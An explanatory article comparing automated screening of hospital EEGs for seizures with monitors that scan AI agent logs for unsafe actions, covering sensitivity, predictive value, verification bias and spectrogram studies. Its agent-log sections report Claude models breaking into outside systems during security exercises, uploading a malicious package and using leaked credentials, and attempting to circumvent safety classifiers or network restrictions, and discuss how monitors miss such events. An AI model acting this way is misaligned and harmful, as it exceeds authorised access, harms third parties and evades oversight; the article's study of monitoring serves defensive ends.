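# Automated screening for rare events in long records: EEG review and AI agent logs

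## Why long records are screened, and how a screen is scored

Automated screening uses a computer program to search records too long for people to read in full and pick out the passages likely to contain a rare event. Hospitals screen electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, for epileptic seizures and for the brief sharp waves that suggest epilepsy. AI developers screen the logs of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, for actions the agents should not have taken. In both fields, few people can recognise the event and nearly all of the record is uneventful, so a screen saves these experts from reading most of it. But because nobody reads the rest, any events the screen misses will probably stay undetected, which makes it hard to judge how well the screen works.

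### The EEG and its reader

To record an EEG, a technician fixes 21 electrodes to the scalp in a standard arrangement, and a machine amplifies the difference in voltage between pairs of inputs. Each difference appears as a wavy line, called a channel, and the channels are stacked one above the other on the page. The voltages come from nerve cells in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. According to Sharma, Nunes and Alkhachroum (2022), in *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, at least 10 square centimetres of cortex must act in unison to produce a signal. A routine recording lasts at least 20 minutes, while continuous monitoring in intensive care lasts 12 to 24 hours or more.

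EEG screens are usually judged against raw review, in which an expert reads the original record page by page. Each page covers only 10 or 20 seconds (Veciana de las Heras, Sala-Padro and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Quantitative EEG in Neurological Emergencies and ICU Clinical Practice*), so at ten seconds a page, one day fills 8,640 pages. Raw review is already fast. In a study of 118 adult patients that Sharma and colleagues review, visual analysis of 24 hours of raw traces took 38 minutes on average, which is almost four pages a second, or half that on 20-second pages.

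The reader first examines the background activity. An awake adult with closed eyes should show a regular rhythm of 8 to 12 waves per second over the back of the head, at nearly the same frequency on both sides. Sleep produces its own normal shapes, some sharp enough to be mistaken for epilepsy. The reader can pick out an electrographic seizure, which is a seizure visible in the EEG, often with no outward sign, only by comparison with this background. *Seminar in Epileptology* (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's definition, which requires either epileptic discharges that average more than 2.5 per second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that lasts at least ten seconds and definitely evolves. A pattern evolves if the frequency, shape or location of its waves unmistakably changes twice in succession. Both changes must go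 in the same direction, according to *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024), so a rhythm that only fluctuates does not qualify.

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, which is the main reason for recording so much EEG there. The proportion of monitored patients found to have seizures varies with the ward and the length of the recording; Bitar and colleagues give a range of 3.3% to 34%.

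A spike is a much smaller target. It is a pointed wave that occurs between seizures and lasts 20 to 70 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the width of a ten-second page. (Its slower relative, the sharp wave, lasts 70 to 200 milliseconds.) Plenty of innocent waves are pointed too, so the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology has drawn up six criteria:

- a sharp or spiky shape
- a duration that differs from that of the background waves
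- asymmetry between the rise and the fall
- a slow wave immediately afterwards
- disruption of the surrounding background
- a distribution over the scalp that a source inside the brain could produce

A wave should meet at least four of the criteria. Experts still disagree about spikes. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues regard over-reading, in which a reader mistakes a normal wave for an epileptic one, as the more common and more troublesome mistake. The patient then receives treatment that may take years to undo.

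### The agent log and its rare events

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, runs in a loop, and decides for itself how to do its task. Its log, or transcript, contains the instructions it received, its replies, its written reasoning (where the developer can see it), every tool call and its result, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. These records grow quickly. In the paper's worked example, agents attempted 40 cybersecurity puzzles ten times each, producing 400 logs, and a single run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A monitor is an automated system that reads such logs and scores or flags them. It may be a simple search for certain words, but it is often another language model.

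The unsafe action in a log may be a single command. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, one of them leaked its credentials, and the model used those credentials to get into a real security vendor's database without authorization. The runs in the four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

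In an agent log, a login with a stolen password looks much like a login with an assigned one. To tell them apart, a reader has to know what the agent's instructions allowed and where the password came from, which may mean going back hours in the log. An EEG reader, by contrast, can usually tell whether a pattern is a seizure from the current page and the ones next to it.

Unsafe actions also appear to be far rarer in agent logs than seizures are in intensive care. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model Claude Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions and, less often, attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic reported the same upper limit for Claude Mythos 5.1. The share of sessions with such an attempt could be higher, because a completion is one response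 from the model and a long session contains many. The figure also leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed.

### Replacing the reader, directing the reader, counting events

The same program can serve three purposes, and they tolerate different errors.

A screening program can replace the expert. A monitor that blocks an AI agent's command before anyone has seen it does this, as would a seizure detector whose alarm automatically triggered a dose of medicine. Missed events and false alarms then take full effect, because no one checks the program's output before it is acted on.

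A screen can be used for triage, directing the expert to certain passages. Veciana de las Heras and colleagues describe how quantitative EEG (qEEG), a family of displays computed from the raw traces, shows many hours of recording in a single view. The most popular display is the spectrogram, which plots signal power by frequency over time and on which a typical seizure looks like a candle flame. The reader finds the flame, opens the raw EEG at that point and decides whether it shows a seizure. This saves a great deal of time, and a false alarm takes only a few moments to dismiss, but a missed seizure is no less serious. Veciana de las Heras and colleagues advise clinicians to read the displays alongside the raw EEG, since compression can hide small changes.

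A screen can also estimate how common an event is. Neurologists do this within a single patient when they measure seizure burden, the share of time that seizures occupy. A burden of 20% in any hour, or 12 minutes, is enough to diagnose status epilepticus, a neurological emergency. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% is an estimate across a population of model outputs. For such estimates, which individual events the screen gets wrong hardly matters, provided that its rates of misses and false alarms are known. Dubois and colleagues likewise separate flagging, where a finding may call for action without formal statistics, from research, where they expect baselines and an account of the uncertainty.

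### The measures

Every score compares the screen with a reference standard, the judgment that counts as the truth. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real events that the screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Specificity, a term common in medicine, is the share of harmless items that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, which engineers call precision, is the share of flags that turn out to be real events.

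EEG studies usually report false positives per hour, because a continuous recording has no natural number of non-seizures to divide by. Logs come in countable units, so their false positives can be reported as a percentage. Reported results for detecting seizures on qEEG vary widely. Veciana de las Heras and colleagues found sensitivities from 26% to 100% and false positive rates from 0.04 to 6.4 an hour, or from one a day to more than 150. The underlying studies used different displays, patients, readers and reference standards, so their sensitivities cannot be compared directly.

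The reference standard needs particular scrutiny. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that accuracy studies treat the standard as 100% accurate and count every disagreement as a test error, although perfect standards are rare. Scalp EEG, for example, can miss seizures. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of 14 patients who had electrodes both on the scalp and inside the skull. The inner electrodes showed seizures in ten patients, and in six of those ten the scalp EEG showed no seizure activity at the time. A detector with perfect sensitivity against raw scalp EEG would have missed these seizures too.

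A careful standard takes a lot of labour. For *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, three experts who had trained at different institutions each marked the beginning and end of every seizure without seeing the others' marks, the video or the clinical notes. To limit fatigue, the researchers encouraged them to rest for at least an hour after two hours of work. For logs, Dubois and colleagues suggest that one careful annotator may be enough for an objective fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but they recommend several for judging harmfulness, ideally ones who do not know what the monitor decided. Such blinding guards against a bias known from medicine, where, as Pavlou and colleagues note, a reader who knows that the test was positive may search harder for disease.

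### A million agent sessions

Suppose a developer has the logs of 1,000,000 agent sessions, and 100 of them contain an unsafe action. That is 0.01%, the same order of magnitude as the ceiling Anthropic reported, though the unit here is the session. The developer's monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Unsafe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
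| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so a reader would open about 112 flagged logs for each real case. At five minutes per log, which is optimistic for a run that lasted a day, reviewing the flagged logs would take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. Reading every log at the same pace would take 83,000 hours. The monitor is therefore useful for triage, since unsafe sessions are about 90 times as common among flagged sessions as in the whole collection. It would be hard to justify using it in place of a reader, because if it stopped sessions automatically, it would interrupt 9,999 harmless ones to catch 90 unsafe ones.

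The low predictive value comes from the rarity of the event. Write *p* for the share of sessions that are unsafe, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, most flags come from harmless sessions, so raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the predictive value only to 1%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 11,000. The same monitor, with its original two rates, would do much better on 1,000 intensive care patients of whom 100 have seizures, a proportion well inside the range that Bitar and colleagues report. It would flag 90 real cases and 9 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right.

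The same arithmetic can make a laboratory test of a monitor misleading. On a test set of 100 unsafe and 100 harmless logs, this monitor would flag 90 of the unsafe logs and 1 of the harmless ones, for a predictive value of 99%. Pavlou and colleagues warn that predictive value cannot be calculated directly from a case-control study, the equivalent design in medicine, because the investigator chooses how many sick and healthy people to include and the data therefore do not reflect how common the disease is. They add that these studies tend to include the sickest patients and the healthiest controls, which also inflates sensitivity and specificity. An AI developer who tests a monitor on blatant, deliberately planted misbehaviour risks the same inflation.

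Estimating the number of unsafe sessions is more delicate still. Counting every flag as an unsafe session would give 10,089, about a hundred times the true number. In principle, the developer can correct this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of sessions flagged, then dividing by *s* − *f*. Here that gives (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate is really 0.99% and the developer still believes it is 1%, the monitor flags 9,989 sessions and the formula gives an estimate of minus 12 unsafe ones. Reading the flagged sessions avoids this problem because it gives a firm count of 90 unsafe ones, but estimating the full 100 from that count still requires knowing the sensitivity.

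### Verification bias

The developer in this example cannot easily know it. Reviewers who read only the flagged logs find 90 unsafe sessions and no misses, because the misses are in the logs they did not read. Calculated from the logs they read, sensitivity is 90 out of 90, or 100%, and specificity is zero, because the monitor had flagged every harmless log among them. This is verification bias in its extreme form. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the milder and more common form, in which people with a positive result are more likely to receive the reference test than people with a negative one. This also makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

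Screening programmes are especially prone to verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the PSA level exceeds a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so there is little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. Statisticians have devised corrections, but according to the study these are inadequate when there are few false negatives. There will nearly always be few when a good monitor searches for rare events. In the million sessions, the 10 missed cases lie among 989,911 unflagged logs, about one in 99,000. Reading a random sample of those logs can put an upper bound on the number of misses, but the sample has to be large.

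After its security incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. An earlier, smaller search had missed the transcripts that held the fourth incident.

### Counting events or counting recordings

Sensitivity also depends on what counts as one item. Seizures cluster heavily. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of 69 critically ill adults in which experts marked 2,950 seizures, all in 25 patients, an average of 118 each. If one recording has 91 seizures and nine others have one each, a detector that finds only the 91 has a sensitivity of 91% per seizure but 10% per recording. A detector that finds exactly one seizure in every recording has a sensitivity of 10% per seizure but 100% per recording. The second detector would be much better for identifying which patients need an expert's attention, but useless for measuring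 seizure burden.

Repeated seizures in a recording generally raise the per-recording figure. If a detector had an even chance of catching each seizure, independently of the others, it would catch at least one in 97% of recordings that contained five. But one patient's seizures tend to resemble one another, so a detector that misses the first may well miss them all.

The same question arises at several levels in agent logs. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in a single message, in a whole transcript and across a population of transcripts. An unsafe session may contain one forbidden command or fifty. For triage, one flag anywhere in the session is enough to send it to a reader, provided the reader looks beyond the flagged line. The unit can also be larger than a log. One of the four incidents Anthropic assessed consisted of four separate runs of the same exercise, all attacking the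 same target. A search that turned up only one of those runs would have found the incident but missed three of its four logs.

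## Spectrogram-guided review of hospital EEG

In spectrogram-guided review, an expert uses the spectrogram to choose which parts of the raw EEG to open. The software condenses the recording so that the expert can look over an hour at a glance, but it does not detect seizures. What the expert can find depends on which features of the EEG remain visible in the spectrogram.

### How software draws a spectrogram

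The mathematics dates from the 1820s, when Joseph Fourier worked out how to break a signal down into waves of different frequencies. As Ng and Westover explain in *Decoding the Spectrogram Rainbow* (2022), the software cuts a channel into segments of two to four seconds, applies the Fourier transform to each segment and plots the results side by side in order of time. Mullen (2017), in *Time-Frequency Analysis of Biophysical Time series*, gives the transform as

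*S*(*f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *x*(*t*) *e*^(−2π*ift*/*N*).

Here *N* is the number of samples in the segment, *x*(*t*) is the voltage at sample *t*, *i* is the square root of −1, and the sum runs from *t* = 0 to *N* − 1. The exponential stands for a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete *f* cycles within the segment. The software multiplies the EEG by each of these waves, sample by sample, and averages the products. If the EEG contains a rhythm of that frequency, the products add up. If it does not, the positive and negative products cancel. Squaring the two averages and adding them together gives the power at that frequency:

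*P*(*f*) = |*S*(*f*)|².

A two-second segment from a channel that records 500 samples a second has *N* = 1,000 samples. A rhythm of three waves a second completes six cycles in the segment, so it appears at *f* = 6. If its waves swing 50 microvolts either side of zero, its power is the square of half that height, or 625 square microvolts. Background waves of 10 microvolts have a power of 25 square microvolts. The larger waves are five times as tall as the background waves but have 25 times the power.

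Squaring also discards the timing of the waves within the segment, and with it much of their shape. A single sharp click and two seconds of steady hiss are easy to tell apart on the raw traces, but they can have nearly the same spectrum because both contain all frequencies in roughly equal amounts. Most of the criteria for a spike concern its shape, so a reader cannot apply them to a spectrogram.

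Segment length also limits the detail in a spectrogram. A two-second segment can separate frequencies 0.5 hertz (cycles per second) apart, and a four-second segment can separate those 0.25 hertz apart. But each segment becomes one column of the picture, so a longer segment shows less precisely when something happened. A lone 70-millisecond spike occupies less than 4% of even a two-second segment, so it has little effect on that column.

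Sixteen channels would give sixteen spectrograms, so the software averages the power of neighbouring channels. It averages power rather than voltage because waves that are out of step on two channels would partly cancel. Averaging makes a seizure harder to see when it appears on only a few channels. Suppose one channel shows the seizure rhythm with a power of 625, and every other channel shows background at 25. The average is 175 over a group of four channels that includes the seizure, or seven times the background, but only 62.5 over all sixteen, or two and a half times the background. Hospital displays therefore show several regions of the head separately.

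Finally, the software plots time along the bottom and frequency up the side, and colours each point by its power, hence the name "color density spectral array". The studies below use the term "compressed spectral array" for the same kind of display.

An hour of EEG on 16 channels at 500 samples a second contains 28.8 million numbers. A spectrogram of that hour built from two-second segments has 1,800 columns. If each column shows frequencies up to 20 Hz in half-hertz steps, it has 40 values, so four regional spectrograms contain 288,000 values, a hundredth of the original number. They fit on one screen, whereas the raw traces would fill 360 ten-second pages. On a monitor 1,800 pixels wide, a ten-second seizure is five pixels across. If the reader fits twelve hours into the same width, the seizure takes up less than half a pixel, so whether it is visible depends on the time scale of the display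 as well as on how the spectrogram is computed.

### Flames, bands and stripes

A smooth wave that repeats three times a second has power only at 3 Hz, while a pointed one also has power at 6 Hz, 9 Hz, 12 Hz and so on. Seizure discharges are often pointed, so a seizure typically appears as the candle flame that readers look for, a sudden block of high power that rises from the slowest frequencies into the faster ones.

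Periodic discharges are sharp waves that recur at fairly regular intervals and, unlike a seizure, do not evolve. They also have power at many frequencies, but the pattern can continue unchanged for a long time, so it forms a level band. Rhythmic delta activity consists of slower, smoother waves and forms a band at lower frequencies. Artifacts are signals that do not come from the brain, such as those from muscle activity or electrode movement. They tend to look ragged and may cover every frequency at once.

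*Teaching the 6 EEG Spectrogram Patterns Using an Infographic* (Marcinski Nascimento, Westover and Nascimento, 2024) presents these shapes as a guide for experts and bedside staff. *A standardized nomenclature for spectrogram EEG patterns* (Zafar, Amorim and colleagues, 2020) examines how well the shapes match the raw EEG. Ten electroencephalographers, specialists who interpret EEGs, scored 115 spectrograms and the corresponding raw samples. The researchers counted seizures together with the "ictal-interictal continuum", a group of borderline patterns that resemble seizures without clearly meeting the definition. The table compares the guide's interpretation with their results.

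| Shape | Appearance | Usual interpretation | What the raw EEG showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid flames | Abrupt block of high power rising from the slowest frequencies | Seizure | Seizure or borderline pattern, 69.4% |
| Irregular flames | Choppy, uneven flames | Artifact | Seizure or borderline pattern, 38.7% |
| Broadband-monotonous | Steady high power reaching above 5 Hz | Periodic discharges | Seizure or borderline pattern, 54.3% |
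| Narrowband-monotonous | Steady high power below 5 Hz only | Rhythmic delta activity | Focal or generalized slowing, 43.8% |
| Stripes | High and low power in alternation | Burst suppression, in which bursts of activity interrupt a nearly flat trace | Burst suppression, 37.2%; generalized suppression, 34.4% |

The specialists agreed closely about the shapes. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 100 is perfect, they scored 94 for solid flames and between 75 and 79 for the other four shapes in the table. However, about three in ten solid flames turned out to be neither a seizure nor a borderline pattern, so agreement on the shape did not guarantee a seizure.

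For a screen, the result for irregular flames is more worrying, because the teaching guide associates them with artifact, yet nearly four in ten corresponded to a seizure or a borderline pattern. A reader who skipped them all would miss real events. The percentages are predictive values, so they will not carry over exactly to another hospital. But no shape in the table is reliable enough for a diagnosis, and Marcinski Nascimento and colleagues say that the reader should always confirm findings on the raw EEG.

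### The protocol on 118 recordings

The best-known test of guided review is *Spectrogram screening of adult EEGs is sensitive and efficient* (Moura, Shafi and colleagues, 2014), which is also the source of the 38 minutes quoted earlier for reading a day of raw EEG. The study used 118 continuous recordings from hospitalized adults, averaging about 18 hours each and totaling 2,092 hours. Three neurophysiologists reviewed them under the following protocol.

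1. The reader takes in the reported findings of the first 30 minutes, which describe the patient's background activity and any abnormality already present.
2. The reader goes through the spectrogram of the remaining hours and looks for suspicious segments.
3. At each suspicious segment, the reader opens 120 seconds of the surrounding raw EEG and decides what it shows.

*Can We Screen EEGs More Efficiently?* (2015), a commentary in *Epilepsy Currents*, adds some practical details. The readers were fellows, physicians in specialist training. Four panels of their display covered two regions on each side of the head, and a fifth compared the two hemispheres. The raw EEG was on a second monitor. The readers could look no more than a minute before or after the marked segment. The commentary describes the first step differently, as a page-by-page reading of the first 20 to 60 minutes. The difference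 hardly affects the time saved, since half an hour of traces takes less than a minute to read at the usual speed.

The same three neurophysiologists also read all the recordings page by page, so differences in speed or skill between two groups of readers can't explain the results. Two more experienced neurophysiologists supplied the reference standard through their own page-by-page review. According to the commentary, the two divided the recordings between them, so the standard for each recording was one expert's judgment rather than a consensus.

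Guided review of 24 hours of EEG took 8 minutes on average, compared with 38 minutes for conventional review. Moura and colleagues put the saving at 78%. Recordings with seizures took longer by either method, at 10 minutes for guided review and 44 for conventional review. At the average speeds, reading the EEG of ten continuously monitored patients would take 80 minutes a day instead of more than six hours.

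The readers found 87.3% of the seizures. The commentary counts 1,192 seizures in 40 of the 118 recordings, so the readers missed roughly 150. It also reports that misses were about twice as common in recordings with seizures shorter than a minute.

The experts read every recording in full, so the study avoids verification bias. But it is retrospective, comes from one centre, and is rated Class IV evidence, the lowest of the four classes that American neurologists use for such studies.

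### A test of the picture alone

Members of the same team had already tried a stricter version on 113 recordings. Two people reviewed the spectrograms without seeing the raw EEG or a report on the first half hour. They marked every stretch that looked uniform, whether or not it looked suspicious. An experienced electroencephalographer then read the raw EEG within 60 seconds of each mark and noted what was there. Afterwards, the same specialist read each entire recording page by page to find what this sampling had missed.

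Thirty-nine of the recordings contained a total of 1,190 seizures, and the method found 89.0% of them. Results for the other patterns were also similar to those in the study of 118 recordings.

| Pattern | Found in the 118 recordings | Found in the 113 recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seizures | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| Epileptiform discharges | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| Periodic epileptiform discharges | 100% | 100% |
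| Rhythmic delta activity | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Focal slowing | 98.7% | 100% |
| Generalized slowing | 100% | 100% |

The patterns at the bottom of the table usually last a long time, so a reader who looks at two minutes of raw EEG from each uniform stretch will almost inevitably see them. In the study of 118 recordings, the report on the first half hour would also have included some of them before anyone looked at a spectrogram. Seizures and isolated epileptiform discharges (the spikes and sharp waves of the previous section) have the lowest figures in both columns, and they can fall entirely outside the two minutes that the reader opens.

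The comparison also suggests that most seizures missed in guided review are in segments that nobody opens. Moura's readers could disagree with the reference standard either because they had not opened the right segment or because they had judged its traces differently from the expert. In the study of 113 recordings, one specialist made both judgments, so differences of opinion between readers could hardly have contributed to the misses. Yet the proportion missed was almost the same, 11% against 12.7% in Moura's study. Better training in reading raw EEG would therefore probably do little to reduce the misses.

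The two studies probably used largely the same recordings, so it would be wrong to treat them as independent confirmation of each other. They have authors in common, and their totals are close. The first had 113 recordings, 39 with seizures, and 1,190 seizures in total; the second had 118 recordings, 40 with seizures, and 1,192 seizures. If so, the similar results show that two ways of using the spectrogram work about equally well on those patients, but they provide little evidence about patients elsewhere. The *Epilepsy Currents* commentary called for other researchers to repeat the work before hospitals relied on it.

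### Finding seizures and finding patients

Spectrogram-guided review missed one seizure in eight, but it did better when the results were counted by patient. Moura's readers identified all 40 patients who had seizures, including all 19 who met the criteria for electrographic status epilepticus. In the study of 113 recordings, one reader's marks led to at least one seizure in all 39 affected patients, and the other reader's marks did so in 38.

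Clinicians have good reason to care more about the second kind of figure, because the first confirmed seizure changes the patient's care. The physician can consider treatment, and the team can read the rest of that recording page by page. Once the reader has found 25 seizures, missing another matters little unless someone is measuring seizure burden. But if the reader finds none of a patient's seizures, the recording is reported as clear and the patient may not be treated for them. Only about a third of the recordings contained seizures, and the share is lower on many wards, so each patient missed is a large share of those the screening was meant to find.

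Repeated seizures raise the detection rate per patient, and affected patients in both studies averaged about 30 seizures each. If a reader has an 87.3% chance of finding each seizure, independently of the others, the risk of missing every seizure in a patient is 12.7% with one seizure, 1.6% with two and 0.2% with three. In practice the risk will fall less steeply, but it must still be greatest among patients with only one or two seizures. A high detection rate among patients who average 30 seizures does not show that readers would reliably identify those with so few.

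Frequent seizures also make lucky hits more likely. The study of 113 recordings counted a seizure as found if a mark fell within 60 seconds of it. If a patient has a one-minute seizure every ten minutes, three minutes in every ten are within range, so a random mark would succeed 30% of the time and several would almost certainly hit at least one seizure. If a patient has only one such seizure in 18 hours, a random mark would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so the reader would need to see something in the spectrogram to find it.

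A few patients with very many seizures do not appear to account for the good overall result. On average, the method found 87.9% of each affected patient's seizures, close to the 89.0% for all seizures pooled. The per-patient average would have been much lower if the method had succeeded only in patients with frequent seizures.

Guided review's 40 successes out of 40 are also compatible with a true miss rate of 7%, or roughly one in every 15 patients with seizures. At that rate, a run of 40 without a miss would still occur about one time in eighteen.

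### Why guided review is triage

Moura's protocol is triage because the reader counts a flame on the spectrogram as a seizure only after confirming it on the raw EEG.

Guided review can tolerate many false detections because the reader can check each one quickly against the EEG traces. The University of Florida's *Automating Critical Care EEG* (2026) cites a result for adults in which spectrograms alone revealed a median of 94.2% of seizures but produced 13.7 false detections for each seizure identified. Using this screen in place of an expert would be dangerous, since most of its positive results would be wrong and treatment for seizures can involve strong sedatives. Under guided review, each false detection gives the reader two more minutes of traces to read, or twelve pages, which takes three or four seconds at the speed of conventional review. A careful look takes longer, but the reader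 still has time to check many suspicious segments, including the irregular flames that often prove to be artifact.

Checking the raw EEG uses up some of the time that the spectrogram saves, depending on how much of it the reader checks. The University of Florida page's review also reports a multicentre study in which readers needed 19 minutes to review six hours of raw EEG and 6 minutes to review the same period on five quantitative displays. With both the displays and the raw EEG, they needed 14.5 minutes, a saving of only 24%, but access to the raw EEG reduced their false detections from one an hour to one every two hours. The much larger saving in Moura's study may be partly due to its limit of two minutes per segment. The limit keeps readers from going back to reading the whole record, but it also means that they see little of the EEG around a suspicious segment.

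The check cannot recover a seizure that the reader overlooked on the spectrogram. In eight minutes at the speed of conventional review, a reader could get through only about five hours of traces, even without spending any time on the spectrogram. The reader therefore sees at least 19 hours of each day only as colours on the spectrogram, and judges that nothing in them needs a closer look.

This judgment takes practice, and the commentary advises readers to gain experience matching the displays to the raw traces before they use the method. It describes the learning curve as considerable, though gentler than for conventional EEG. Hospitals have nevertheless had nurses read spectrograms after brief training, because nurses are at the bedside when no specialist is there.

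## Which seizures the summaries miss

Readers of a spectrogram are more likely to miss a seizure that is weak, brief or confined to a few channels, because it may barely show on the display. Strong seizures that recur every few minutes are hard to overlook. A detection rate like the 87.3% in Moura's study therefore depends on the kinds of seizure in the recordings. *Sensitivity of quantitative EEG for seizure identification in the intensive care unit* (Haider, Esteller and colleagues, 2016) lists results for each recording, so it is possible to see which recordings had missed seizures.

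### Fifteen epochs, read in three ways

Haider took one six-hour stretch of EEG (an epoch) from each of 15 intensive care patients, chosen to cover a variety of patterns. Twelve epochs contained a total of 126 seizures. Five of those twelve also contained frequent periodic discharges or rhythmic delta activity, which readers can mistake for seizures.

Nine experts read the raw EEG, with three assigned to each epoch. A seizure entered the reference standard if at least two of the three marked it and their marks overlapped by at least half its duration. Nine other experts, all with at least a year's experience of quantitative EEG, used a panel of five summary displays, including a spectrogram. For each epoch, three of them saw only the summaries and another three could also open the raw EEG. The researchers ran a commercial seizure detector on the same epochs and hid its output from the readers.

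A reader's mark counted as a detection if it fell within 2.5 minutes of the start of a seizure, or within one minute on a stricter count. The readers' lower sensitivities in the table come from the stricter count. The review times and the readers' false detections come from the multicentre study that the University of Florida page cites.

| Method | Sensitivity | False detections per hour | Median time for six hours of EEG |
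|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries alone | 51–67% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| Summaries with raw EEG | 63–68% | 0.5 | 14.5 minutes |
| Seizure detector | about 26% | 0.07 | not applicable |
| Raw EEG alone | reference standard | not applicable | 19 minutes |

(The bottom row of the paper's own table has other averages for false detections: 2.09, 0.12 and 0.08 an hour. But the epochs listed above that row average 0.48 for readers with raw EEG, which agrees with the 0.5 in the text.)

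At 19 minutes for six hours, reading a full day of raw EEG would take 76 minutes, twice as long as Moura's readers needed. The researchers had asked the slower readers to mark every seizure, however brief, which hospital readers seldom do. This probably explains some of the difference.

False detections varied widely between epochs. In epoch 7, readers who saw only the summaries made seven false detections an hour and found a third of the four seizures, or about 31 false detections for each correct one. Readers who could check the raw EEG made one false detection an hour in that epoch and found 58% of the seizures. In epoch 5, which contained 49 seizures, neither group made any false detections.

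### How frequent seizures raise the score

The next table gives the sensitivity in each epoch with seizures, using the 2.5-minute tolerance. "Brief" seizures last up to a minute and "prolonged" ones last more than five minutes. Amplitude, the height of the waves, is relative to the patient's background activity. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above.

| Epoch | Seizures | Duration | Amplitude | Summaries alone | With raw EEG | Detector |
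|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 49 | Brief | High | 97% | 97% | 24% |
| 1 | 23 | Brief | High | 97% | 52% | 22% |
| 9 | 13 | Brief | High | 92% | 79% | 54% |
| 10 | 12 | Brief | Low | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 11 | 10 | Intermediate | High | 77% | 87% | 20% |
| 6 | 7 | Brief | Equal | 71% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | Prolonged | Low | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 7 | 4 | Brief | Equal or low | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Prolonged | High | 100% | 100% | 100% |
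| 3 | 1 | Prolonged | Low | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | Brief | High | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 1 | Intermediate | High | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Mean of the 12 epochs | | | | 67% | 68% | 35% |
| All 126 seizures pooled | | | | 82% | 76% | 23% |

Haider and colleagues averaged sensitivity across epochs, so an epoch with one seizure counts as much as an epoch with 49. This gives 67% for the summaries alone. Pooling the seizures, so that each counts equally, gives about 82% from the same marks.

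Most of the difference comes from two patients. Epoch 5 contains 39% of all the seizures, and the readers found 97% of those. Excluding that epoch lowers the pooled figure to 73%, and excluding epoch 1 as well lowers it to 63%. The seizures within each of these epochs resemble one another, and the paper notes that a reader who has recognised the first can quickly find the rest. Forty-nine detections in one patient are therefore much weaker evidence than one detection in each of 49 patients.

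Pooling can even change which method looks better. Access to the raw EEG makes almost no difference to sensitivity when results are averaged by epoch, but it appears to lower sensitivity from 82% to 76% when they are pooled. The cause is epoch 1, from a patient whose periodic discharges sometimes evolved into seizures. One of the three readers with access to the raw EEG marked none of the epoch's 23 seizures, probably taking them for more periodic discharges, as one of the experts who reviewed the raw EEG had done. Without epoch 1, the readers with raw EEG have slightly higher pooled sensitivity than those without it, at 82% against 79%.

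Engineers who test automatic detectors have not settled on one way of averaging. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposed common scoring rules, and a competition that used them averages results by patient. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that analyse EEGs, also scores by patient, so patients with more recordings do not count for more. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a method for testing detectors against noise and other disturbances, pools the counts over a whole collection, so its scores are not directly comparable with the competition's.

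The number of seizures depends partly on convention. The SzCORE rules merge seizures less than 90 seconds apart and split any that last more than five minutes. In epoch 2 of Haider's study, two of the three experts who read the raw EEG marked a single prolonged seizure where the third marked many short ones.

The pooled figure is suited to measuring seizure burden, and the per-patient average is suited to finding patients who need attention. But neither 67% nor 82% can predict the result on an ordinary ward, because Haider selected the epochs for variety, and they may not reflect the mix of patients there.

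### Four epochs with one seizure each

Averaging by patient also has a drawback. A detector can score only 0% or 100% on a recording with a single seizure, so a few lucky or unlucky cases can change the average a lot. In Haider's study, the software found three of the four seizures that were alone in their epochs, but only 26 of the other 122. Those three successes raise its average over the twelve epochs to 35%, but the paper reports about 26%.

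Four isolated seizures are too few to show that the software is good at finding them. It found three, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for its detection rate. A detector that caught 23% of seizures, the software's pooled rate, would find at least three out of four about one time in 25.

Amplitude explains the pattern better. The three single seizures that the software found all had high amplitude, and the one it missed had low amplitude. The same holds for the rest of the table. The software found at least one seizure in each of the seven epochs with high-amplitude seizures, and none of the 28 seizures in the other five.

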